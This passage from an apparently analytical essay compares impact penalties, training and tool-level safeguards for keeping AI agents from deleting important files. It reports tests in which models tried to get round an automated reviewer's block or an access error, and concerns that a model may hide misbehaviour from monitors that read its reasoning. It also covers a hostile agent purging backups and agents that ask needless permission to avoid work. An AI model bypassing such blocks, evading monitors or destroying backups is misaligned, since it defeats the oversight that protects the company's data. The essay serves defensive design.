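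If the description also includes what the readers know, no step leads back to the state in which they hadn't seen the list, so the penalty rises to 1 / 2, or 0.5. But an invitation to lunch now gets the same penalty, because its readers can't forget it either.

The designer could add more detail, such as what each reader learned and how sensitive that information was. Lindner and colleagues warn, as Armstrong and Levinstein had, that too much detail can lead an agent to base decisions on irrelevant differences. An agent that forecasts online sales, for instance, shouldn't model each potential customer separately. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced agent may benefit from changing its own description of the world, and the designer would then lose control over how detailed that description is.

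A language model can classify salaries as more sensitive than lunch without such a list. This is probably the strongest argument for training, and Astra's low rate of unauthorized messages suggests that training can make a model act on some of these distinctions. The tools can add a fixed rule, such as holding any message that has an attachment and goes to more than ten people. That rule would catch the salary list, but not a salary pasted into an email to one person.

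### Foreseeing the damage

Tool designers have to foresee every way an agent could lose the footage, but they don't have to foresee why it would.

To use a penalty, the designer has to foresee what might matter to people and include it in the description of the world. The designer also needs a program that predicts the effects of each action. This was easy for the shared drive, which had one folder in three states and no readers, but it is already harder for the email.

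Trainers have to foresee enough kinds of situation for the model to recognize new ones. OpenAI tested this with tasks it created after Astra's training was complete. In one set, each task began just after an automated reviewer in Codex had blocked a command as unsafe. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra never tried to get past the block, while Sol tried in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3 percent of runs, Sol exploited gaps in a reviewer that OpenAI had deliberately set up badly.

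Another set of tasks used ordinary barriers, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around them in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that would probably have stopped some of the attempts. Even so, Astra's training carried over much better to explicit refusals than to error messages. A company that wants its agent to leave a folder alone should therefore have the tool return a message explaining why the folder is off limits, instead of a bare error.

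### Mistaken agents and hostile ones

An impact penalty depends on what the agent believes. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that "old-shoot" is a duplicate of a folder elsewhere, and deleting a duplicate carries no penalty. The expected penalty for deletion is 0.05 × 0.63, or about 0.03, the same as for holding. With λ at 5, deleting is worth 10.8 points and holding 9.8, so the agent deletes what is in fact the only copy. A trained model can make the same mistake, although it can learn to check before it acts. A limit in the tools works whatever the agent believes. If Sol's permission had covered only the three machines the user named, Sol could not have acted on the other three.

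An agent that works against its users is a harder case. It may delete the footage even though it recognizes that the footage matters, either to get rid of it or to use the space for something else. A copy on the second disk still protects the company, provided that the agent can't purge the copy, as ransomware does with snapshots, or get the password of someone who can.

A penalty in the training reward gives the agent a reason to preserve options while it learns. The penalty stops after training unless the developer applies it to each choice, as Overman and Bayati do. Otherwise, the company has to hope that the agent learned to avoid damage in general, not just the damage that the training program could measure.

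It is also hard to tell from tests whether training has made a hostile agent safe. After examining Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, because they may have learned to evade detection. Sol had shown considerable awareness of its situation and had reasoned about the test environment.

Astra shows far fewer bad tendencies, but OpenAI also found that it has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The better scores could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less or that it hides misbehavior better. Most of the evidence that it can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to, so this doesn't show that Astra hides anything of its own accord. In the previous generation, OpenAI found that Sol described its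 planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5, which made them easier to detect for a monitor that could read only its reasoning.

A company can protect the footage without first settling whether the better scores reflect real caution, because a copy that the agent can't reach is just as useful either way.

### The cost of caution and the quality of the evidence

Safeguards in the tools are usually cheap. At two cents per gigabyte a month, holding the footage for 30 days costs $4. The main expense comes when the company needs the space immediately and has no second disk. If the reward penalizes deletion too strongly, the agent leaves the drive full, which might stop the company's orders.

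A model that is too cautious keeps asking questions. In one of its monitoring tests, OpenAI looks for agents that ask permission when the task is clear and no rule requires it, and treats this as a way of avoiding work. An agent that stopped to ask about everything would score zero on every harmful outcome in Astra's workplace test, so a company also needs to know how many tasks the agent finished and how many questions it asked.

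Quarantine and soft deletion have a long record in widely used products, including well-documented failures, so their weak points are known. The evidence for impact penalties comes almost entirely from small simulated worlds and text games. These experiments show clearly how a sensible-looking reward can go wrong, but nobody has shown that the penalties protect a real shared drive.

Safeguards from training are already in widely used products, but most measurements of them come from the companies that sell the models. Users' reports are more independent, though they don't show how many clean-ups went well. I would give the companies' tests the most weight when they compare two models on the same tasks, as OpenAI did with Sol and Astra, and the least when they produce a single score of zero.

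### Combining them

For files, safeguards in the tools should come first, because they work even when the agent is wrong. Training matters most for messages and payments, and for dangers that nobody has listed. An impact measure is probably best used the way Lindner and colleagues suggested, to trigger a request for approval. Where there are only a few states and the company knows them well, the software around the agent can calculate how many of them each action would make unreachable.

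On the shared drive, the agent would look inside "old-shoot" and propose moving it. The software would calculate a penalty of 0.05 for a hold with a purge in 30 days, allow the move and send the owner the purge date. A request to delete the footage outright would get a penalty of 0.63 and wait for a person to review it. The software should use the storage system's records, so that the agent's mistaken belief about a duplicate doesn't lower the penalty. A separate check would examine the recipients and attachments of emails.

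Suppose the trained agent picks the wrong folder in one clean-up out of 1,000, and the tools save 95 percent of wrongly chosen folders. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the company permanently loses a folder in one clean-up out of 20,000. They may not be independent, because an agent eager enough to ignore the owner's wishes may also be more likely to find the one route that bypasses the second disk. The company should therefore test the tools with an agent told to free the space by any means, as well as with one that behaves well.

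The safeguards can also interfere with each other during training. If a model practises only on drives where every deletion is recoverable, and loses no reward when the files are restored, it may learn that deleting the wrong folder doesn't matter. It could then delete the wrong folder on a drive with no second disk to restore it from. Developers can avoid this by penalizing wrong deletions in training even when a copy survives, and by including some practice drives that have no second disk.
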